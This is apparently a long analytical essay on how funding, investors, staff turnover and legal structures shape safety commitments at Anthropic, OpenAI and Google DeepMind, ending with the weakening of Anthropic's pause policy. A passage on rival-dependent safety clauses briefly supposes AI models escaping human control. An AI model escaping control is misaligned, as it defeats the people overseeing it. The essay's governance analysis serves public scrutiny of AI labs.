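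For now, Anthropic can probably afford some delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, counts $131 billion in cash before the offering. Together with the proceeds of the offering, that would cover more than half of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, before any revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that when there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they can then pay for both speed and safety. A lab can raise a lot of money without weakening its safety purpose, but committing nearly all of it in advance leaves less room to act on that purpose.

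### How funders gain influence

A donor's main power over a nonprofit is to stop giving. Musk had that power over OpenAI in 2017, when he sought control of the proposed for-profit company. Donations also become impractical once costs reach billions of dollars, and even a rich backer with strong views about safety soon becomes a minor one. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round for Anthropic in 2021. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the company's May 2026 round, which was more than 500 times larger, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Tallinn could take the place of investors who were less careful about safety only while Anthropic was raising small sums.

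A venture fund normally has to return money to its own investors within about a decade, so it wants the company to grow and then be sold or listed on a stock market. It can ask for a board seat or a veto over major decisions. It often has the most influence just before the next funding round, when the company needs to convince investors that it is growing. Genentech was in this position when Thomas Perkins provided its first funding in installments. The frontier labs have been through many more rounds, and each time they have had to persuade investors that they were keeping up.

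The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, whose owner, Musk, runs a rival AI business. Even without votes, suppliers can influence a lab because they can hurt it by delivering late or raising prices. Anthropic is now leasing computing capacity in data centers of its own to depend on them less, but the leases bring $125.2 billion in rent over five years, which increases its need for revenue.

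DeepMind has the simplest arrangement because Google owns and funds it. It doesn't have to seek new investors, but it has no other funder to turn to if Google wants a product sooner.

Some of these companies have invested in more than one lab. Microsoft and Nvidia took part in OpenAI's March round and bought Anthropic stock in November. In the race model's terms, such an investor should have lower enmity than one with a stake in a single lab, because it profits whichever lab wins. But suppliers also earn more when labs buy more chips, so they have little reason to want the race to slow down.

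Anthropic's founders keep just over half of the ordinary votes, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so public shareholders cannot outvote them. But shareholders can sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it must weigh a public benefit against their interests. If so, the safety purpose lowers the share price, which managers can see every day.

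Mowshowitz thinks this audience has already influenced what Anthropic says. He reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. This is weak evidence of mission drift, because a prospectus is a sales document written with lawyers, and Anthropic's first funding announcement used equally mild language about catastrophe. The expectation of losing is stronger evidence, because it implies that the company cannot accept falling behind.

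Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the need for capital leads Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to choose money over mission whenever the two conflict, whatever their legal form. That claim is too strong if Tallinn was right that Anthropic held back its first chatbot for safety reasons. But that was before the company committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and a similar delay would cost far more now.

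### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's purpose can also change because its staff changes. A small lab with an unusual mission attracts people who share it, and some of OpenAI's first researchers turned down higher pay elsewhere to join. Once a lab is large and famous, it attracts people who want interesting work, good colleagues and valuable stock. Many of them may also care about safety, but it is less often the reason they came.

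Growth alone can greatly reduce the share of a lab's employees who joined because of safety. Suppose 60 of the first 100 employees joined for that reason, but only 180 of the next 900 did. The share falls from 60 percent to 24 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. If a third of the safety-minded employees then resign over a dispute, it falls to about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, and no lab publishes real ones.

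Even a few resignations matter, because the people who care most about safety are usually the first to leave. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, the company lost some of the people most likely to object to a hasty release, and it gained a competitor. Those who left could run their own lab as they thought best, but their departure may have made OpenAI less careful.

Safety-minded staff have more power if they stay and can credibly threaten to leave. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a lab that needs them has a business reason to keep its promises. The threat is weaker if employees would lose valuable stock by leaving, or if they think every other lab is worse.

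At Anthropic, the views of ordinary employees may also affect who controls the company. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that can elect most of the company's board. Hiring could therefore gradually weaken or strengthen one of Anthropic's main safeguards.

### Why the pressure was weaker in early biotechnology

Genentech needed only about two and a half years and very little money to develop a product that a large company would pay for. Eli Lilly then paid for factories, trials and sales. Genentech could have lost a patent or the Lilly contract if it had been a few months late. That risk was serious because Lilly was also funding one of Genentech's competitors in the insulin race. But Genentech had no huge computing bill to pay in the meantime, and if it had lost the race, it could still have made growth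 hormone.

Losing was also easier for Genentech to accept than it is for an AI lab. A rival that made insulin first would win a market, but it would not control a technology that might transform every other industry, so nobody at Genentech needed to believe that the world would be safer if their company won.

The Food and Drug Administration would not let anyone sell a new drug without safety tests, so drug companies could gain little by skipping them. Clinical trials later made drug development very expensive, and the need for capital helped push Genentech to sell a majority stake to Roche. But every competitor in the American market had to pay for trials too, so a company did not fall behind by testing its drugs.

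## Legal structures meant to protect the founding purpose

The founders of the AI labs had no law like the one that makes every drug company test its products, so they tried to restrain their companies mostly through internal rules about who elects the directors, who receives the profits and who can stop a release. By late 2026 the three labs had quite different arrangements.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
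|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Public benefit corporation listed on the stock market |
| Who elects the directors | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company | The OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven, and the founders decide the other three |
| Who gets the profits | Alphabet's shareholders | Shareholders, including the Foundation with 26% | Shareholders, including a public benefit fund with about 5% |
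| Main test so far | Failed talks on independence, which ended in 2021 | The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 | No public conflict yet between the Trust and management |

### DeepMind

Genentech's founders had made no safety promise that Roche could break when it bought the company. When DeepMind's founders sold to Google in January 2014, Google agreed, at their request, to set up a board to review the ethics and safety of DeepMind's technology and to keep the technology out of military use. Nobody outside the two companies could read or enforce these private terms, and Google would soon own all of DeepMind and control its budget.

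The ethics board met at SpaceX in 2015. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended, and both later helped start OpenAI. The board seems never to have met again, and Google did not publish its members' names. DeepMind wanted outside board members who understood advanced AI and took it seriously, but there were few such people in 2015, and some of them were about to become competitors.

In 2016 DeepMind invited a panel of outside reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel published annual reports that included criticism. It closed after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

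DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a separate legal structure, like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It had little reason to give way, since it had covered DeepMind's losses for years and Alphabet had recently written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave the computers and most of the research behind.

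In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined group. This gave him more influence over Google's most powerful models than he would have had at a small independent institute, which is an advantage if safety depends on who leads. The merger also made DeepMind responsible for Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products, so delaying a model for safety reasons now costs Google much more than delaying a research paper did.

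In February 2025, Google dropped its published pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That is a discouraging public sign on military use, though Google may have honored the spirit of the 2014 terms in ways outsiders cannot see. Ordinary shareholders could not have stopped the change, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. The final decision about DeepMind therefore rests largely with them rather than with DeepMind's own founders.

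### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit to try to avoid having an owner. In 2019, when computing had become too expensive for donors to fund, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and many billions later, but it got no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

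That board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI depended on its staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

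An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about AI safety, so the crisis was not a direct contest between safety and profit. But the board would probably have faced at least as much anger if it had removed Altman to delay a product, since a delay would also have reduced the value of the employees' shares. The board had full legal authority over the chief executive, but its decision to remove him held for less than a week.

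In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its offices in California, and each state's attorney general oversees charities there. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake.

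The attorneys general attached conditions. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two.

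In return, investors got rid of the cap on their profits. Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, using an invented figure for easy arithmetic, that the caps would have let investors and staff take $700 billion before the rest went to the Foundation. If OpenAI ended up worth $800 billion, the Foundation would have received $100 billion under the old deal, but its 26 percent stake would be worth $208 billion. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9.3 trillion under the old deal, and its stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

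The cap mattered most if AI made one company richer than any before it, the outcome OpenAI's founders had talked about in 2015. The new deal is better for the Foundation if OpenAI is very successful but falls short of that. It also gives the Foundation a more direct interest in a high share price than it had when investors were paid first.

The conditions are strong, but they depend on the Foundation's directors enforcing them against the company. When the restructuring took effect, all of those directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, but she thought that for people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

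Delaware gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he was previously a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust but resigned in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a US government institute.

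Christiano is less likely than his colleagues to go along with a bad decision just because it is profitable, but he is one director among several. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether to release a model, and that decision stands unless the safety committee overrules it.

### Anthropic's Trust and share classes

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked within OpenAI's structure and chose a different one. They set up a company that could sell shares to ordinary investors, and gave a separate group the power to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this group as five members with no financial stake in the company. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as years passed or the company reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic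 Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them. It did not fill the fourth until April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving its appointees a majority. One of them resigned the following month, and his seat was still empty in early October. For about five months, the Trust's appointees therefore held only half of the occupied seats, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

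Anthropic rearranged the other votes when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
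| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share decides ordinary shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders, mostly investors, elected one, according to loops. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

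The founders can keep this control even after giving away 80 percent of their stock, as each has pledged to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, so together the pledges are worth roughly $110 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into a fund for charitable grants and other work that supports its mission.

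No single founder controls the Class F share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share generally follows the split among the Class A holders, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. This partly answers the objection that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman made to one-man control of OpenAI in 2017. But it protects Anthropic much less if most of the founders turn away from the founding purpose than if only one does.

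The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the public would then elect the three directors that the founders now choose, and the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. To replace most of a staggered board, a hostile buyer would normally need to win at least two annual elections. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for now, and he expects the Trust to run it once the share disappears.

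Amazon and Google each own a large part of Anthropic but have almost no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6 and 13.4 percent, respectively. Google also fully owned another safety-minded lab, but it cannot choose Anthropic's directors because its shares in the company are nonvoting.

### How independent the Trust is

A board majority gives the Trust a lot of power, because directors can dismiss the chief executive. But one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval, so it can fill only three of the seven seats on its own. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its main way to stop a dangerous release would be to persuade its directors to act or to replace them. That could take too long if a launch were days away.

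The founders also have some influence over who the trustees are. They helped choose the first ones. Existing trustees now elect new ones to one-year terms, renewable without limit, but they must give advance notice to the board committee that handles nominations. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for such a committee, to protect shareholders from insiders. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which it created to protect the public, controls most of the board.

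Anthropic described the Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are experienced and probably hard to intimidate, but none is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Since Christiano left, trustees who doubt what Anthropic's staff say about a model have had to rely more on outside advice.

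Outsiders argued for years over whether anyone could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops examined the company's charter and found that it gave shareholders no way to override the Trust without its consent, so any such power had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that key terms were still secret four days before the prospectus came out.

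Anthropic finally published the trust agreement with its prospectus. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the critics were worried about the wrong group, because these insiders could remove the Trust to speed up a release and Amazon cannot.

Requiring employees to agree has advantages as a safeguard, since many of them joined because they cared about safety. But they also own stock, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided almost unanimously with the chief executive. The board discovered during that crisis that it could not act against its employees. Anthropic's founders have given employees a formal role in advance, which is more honest about where power lies in such a company, but it leaves the Trust weakest in a dispute where the founders and staff agree.

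Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for about three years despite repeated requests, and published it when it needed permission to sell shares to the public. It could have published the agreement earlier with little downside, so it does poorly on the disclosure test here, even though it has disclosed a good deal about the dangers of its models.

### The listing

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, and they began trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold shares. The underwriters then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. By the end of the second day, Anthropic's shares had risen to $88.91.

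Anthropic warned the buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the result of any shareholder vote. It could sell on these terms because demand for its shares was high, but founder control is also common in technology, and only the Trust is really unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

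Angry shareholders cannot replace the board on these terms, but Anthropic still faces the other financial pressures, such as its computing bills.

### How the mission statements changed

The wording of the missions has changed along with the structures, though not always in the same direction. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, which Lévesque quotes, OpenAI gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, it described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

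The lost phrase about financial return is better evidence of drift than the loss of "safely", which critics noticed most, because OpenAI now has shareholders who expect a return and can earn one without limit. OpenAI's 2018 public charter had already used nearly the same wording without "safely", and it separately promised to try to build safe AI. The 2025 settlement also set enforceable safety duties, which matter more than one word in a tax return.

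Anthropic's original certificate of incorporation committed it to responsible AI development "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed the ending to "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The new wording fits concern about catastrophe somewhat better, because human extinction would end any long-term benefit. But neither version mentions safety or commits the company to withhold anything, and Anthropic could defend almost any product under either.

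DeepMind's mission statement became more cautious as its founders' legal power to insist on caution shrank. In its early years, the company wanted to solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else. Google DeepMind's mission is now to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The company added the word "responsibly" after the founders had lost their bid for independence.

### Who can go to court

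Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how directors balance a company's public benefit against other interests. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Listing therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that KSL reported before the offering, 2 percent would have cost about $30 billion. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a small charity or a moderately rich critic could afford.

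Shareholders who sued over this duty would still find it hard to win. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision, without a personal conflict of interest, that some sensible person could approve. A board could release a risky model and argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, and a judge would be unlikely to overrule the board. People who own no shares have no claim under this duty, even if the company's AI harms them.

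Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal protection when they choose caution than directors of a traditional corporation do. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of a traditional corporation must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance it against other interests, as Gadinis (2026) describes in *Berkeley Law professor*. An Anthropic director can therefore cite the company's purpose as a legal reason to delay a profitable model, or the shareholders' interests as a reason to release it. The legal form mainly gives directors more choice, so the result depends on who they are.

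The trust agreement has separate rules about who can enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders must together hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and keep them throughout the case. If about a third of Anthropic's stock is nonvoting, they would need to hold roughly $100 billion worth at the same valuation. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement. In practice it is a contract among insiders, and a member of the public who thinks they are ignoring it cannot sue to enforce it.

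OpenAI has a public enforcer that Anthropic lacks. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose or if OpenAI breaks the 2025 terms. They got this power because OpenAI began as a charity and needed their consent to change. The government could set conditions because it had something OpenAI needed, as NIH did with its grant recipients. Anthropic and DeepMind began as companies, so no state official had the same chance to set conditions.

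In 2024 Musk himself sued OpenAI in federal court to enforce its founding purpose, arguing that it had betrayed the charitable mission for which he had given it money. The court dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The trial brought out the emails and diary entries about the founders' motives, but the court did not rule on whether their promises were binding or whether OpenAI had broken them. The case therefore gives other donors little guidance beyond the importance of suing promptly.

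### Whether money always wins

The three labs have similar missions but different legal structures. Lévesque found that they all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest, which suggests that legal structure has little effect on their conduct.

Much of the record supports her. Google refused to give DeepMind independence and then gave it products to build. OpenAI's investors accepted a cap on their returns when the company was small and got rid of it once the company was valuable. The one board that openly defied a chief executive lost most of its members within days. These events happened under three different legal forms, so a bad choice of form by one group of founders cannot explain them all.

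Anthropic provides the best evidence on the other side. In spring 2026 it held back Claude Mythos, then its most capable model, from general release and gave access only to selected organizations. The founders wrote in the prospectus that they had waited until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." Gadinis treats the decision as an example of the company clearly applying its principles. Anthropic gave up this revenue while facing hundreds of billions of dollars in future computing bills, so Lévesque's claim about *any* tension is too strong.

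The founders' account comes from a letter meant to sell shares, and it gives no figure for the lost revenue. The decision may have served Anthropic's long-term financial interest as well as its purpose. Its main customers are large businesses such as banks and drugmakers, which pay partly for reliability, so Anthropic could lose more from a disaster than from a delay. Selective access also let some of those customers use the model. But a company that cared only about money would have been tempted to release the model anyway, because the revenue would have been immediate and the disaster might never have happened.

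The case is better evidence about Anthropic's leaders than about the Trust. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another executive make the final judgment on whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Trust must also approve the company's risk report when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other AI systems already pose similar risks. This is a real check on the careful-builder argument, since outsiders should be suspicious of the reasoning that "someone else would do it anyway." But nobody has reported that the Trust forced the company to withhold Mythos. The founders appear to have wanted to withhold it, and the company's structure allowed them to do so.

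The same decision would have been harder for DeepMind's founders, because Google could have overruled them. At an ordinary Delaware corporation with scattered shareholders, investors could have argued that the directors had sacrificed profit without good reason. So Anthropic's structure probably protects leaders who want to be careful. No one has yet shown that any of the three structures can restrain leaders who don't want to be careful, and the OpenAI board's experience suggests that restraining them would be difficult.

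Sharma proposes that, before approving a launch, boards plan for a 90-day delay to see whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards. At the rate of its commitments for the year after September 2026, Anthropic would owe about $17.4 billion over 90 days. It kept about $117 billion from selling shares alone, enough to cover that several times over without any revenue. Anthropic's directors therefore could not give running out of money as a reason for declining to delay a dangerous model in the next year.

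## Safety commitments under pressure from rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026, nine months before its share sale raised enough cash for it to withstand a long delay. OpenAI and Google have also abandoned or loosened prominent safety promises since 2018. But competition has not undone every commitment, since OpenAI and Anthropic each kept one in 2026 even though it required some sacrifice.

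| Company | Commitment | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | April 2018 | Weakened: never used, and missing from the company's 2026 principles |
| Google | Build no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Dropped in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on alignment research | July 2023 | Dropped in practice by May 2024 |
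| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | September 2023 | Weakened in February 2026: now applies in two situations |
| Anthropic | Keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans | In force by January 2026 | Kept, at the cost of Pentagon business |
| OpenAI | Release only models that meet its own alignment standards | In force by September 2026 | Kept in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra |

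### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while it was still a pure nonprofit. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

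In the race model's terms, a lab that meant this promise would have almost no enmity toward a careful rival. But OpenAI kept every judgment for itself, including which rivals shared its values and how close they were to building AGI. Keeping the promise also became far more expensive once OpenAI had shareholders and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

As late as February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter's promise to step aside as a safeguard, along with the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles left out the promise. The article linked the principles' weaker emphasis on AGI to a blog post in which Sam Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said that the answer was for nobody to have the ring. That is a reason both to spread the technology widely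 and not to step aside for anyone. OpenAI has not formally repealed the clause, and its website still carried the Charter in June 2026.

OpenAI came closest to joining a safety-minded rival in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, its board offered Dario Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both (Dubach, *Two Anthropics*, 2026). There is no sign that the directors were invoking the Charter, and most of them lost their seats within days. A board that did invoke it would have to persuade the same staff and investors to stop competing.

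Bad drafting explains much of this, since nobody outside OpenAI could ever say that the condition had been met. Competition is probably why OpenAI never fixed the clause. If Mallaby's account of ChatGPT's release is right, OpenAI rushed it out in response to a rumor about a careful rival's product.

### The 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

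OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its 2023 computing power was smaller than it sounded, because the amount was fixed while the company kept buying chips. If its computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1 percent of its total by July 2026. Keeping the promise would have been hardest in the first year, when chips were scarce and ChatGPT's popularity had created huge demand for them.

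Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, saying that it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

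OpenAI could reply that the four years run until July 2027 and that safety work elsewhere in the company counts toward the total. Outsiders can't check this without published figures. But nothing in 2023 or 2024 suggested that the problem had become easier, and the pledge's loose wording did not stop OpenAI from giving the team more chips. Competition is the most likely reason the team was short of them, though Sutskever's part in dismissing Altman probably made matters worse.

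### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. That June the company published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms. In October Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the necessary certifications, so the pledge may have cost it less than the contract's full value.

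On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." These principles allow a weapon if Google judges that it has taken enough care, which is much harder for an outsider to check than whether Google is building weapons at all.

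Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in a joint post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

This is the clearest case of a company giving competition as its reason, though Hassabis and Manyika meant competition between countries more than between companies. They may sincerely have changed their minds about military work as the world became more dangerous. Still, DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google in 2014, and eleven years later one of them, Hassabis, co-signed the announcement that dropped Google's public version of the ban. He did not say that Google had overruled him. The founding purpose on military use therefore seems to have changed among DeepMind's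 leaders as well as at Google.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By May 2025 all three frameworks allowed for weaker safeguards if other labs did not keep up:

- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
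- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.
- Anthropic put its version in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

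All three rest on the argument that a lab should consider how much risk it adds. If a careless company already sells a model that helps people make biological weapons, attackers will use that one, and a second company's safeguards prevent very little. This argument is persuasive for misuse, because attackers need only one unsafe model, but much less so for loss of control, where every unsafe model is a separate danger. If each of two models has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, running both raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 10 percent.

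In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could do much better without inventing anything. They warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. One lab could lower its safeguards because another had, and a third could follow, without any of them breaking a promise.

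The scores cover what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues concede that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They also found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear explanation, though not all changes do. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

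The labs wrote the clauses about rivals before any rival had triggered them, so new evidence cannot explain why the clauses exist. In them, the labs warn honestly that a lab may not keep its safety commitments alone. The clauses also make those commitments weakest when a reckless competitor is close, which is when the race model predicts the most danger.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy used "if-then" rules. If a model reached a certain level of danger, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the company's 2023 statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when its models advanced faster than its precautions.

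The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that standard, which protects against theft by criminals and most other attackers outside governments. The 2026 version, which took effect on February 24, replaced the general rule with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

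Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain conditions, and only if the model is "highly capable", roughly meaning that it could double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close to a similar model | No training or release without the required safeguards | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
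| Every close rival has strong safety measures | The same | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one close rival is careless | The same, but the footnote lets Anthropic lower the requirements | No promise to delay |

The last situation is normal in a race. The footnote makes the change there less drastic than some headlines suggested, but Anthropic no longer has to justify going ahead, as it did under the old policy, and now has to stop only if special conditions hold. It still promises unconditionally to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones.

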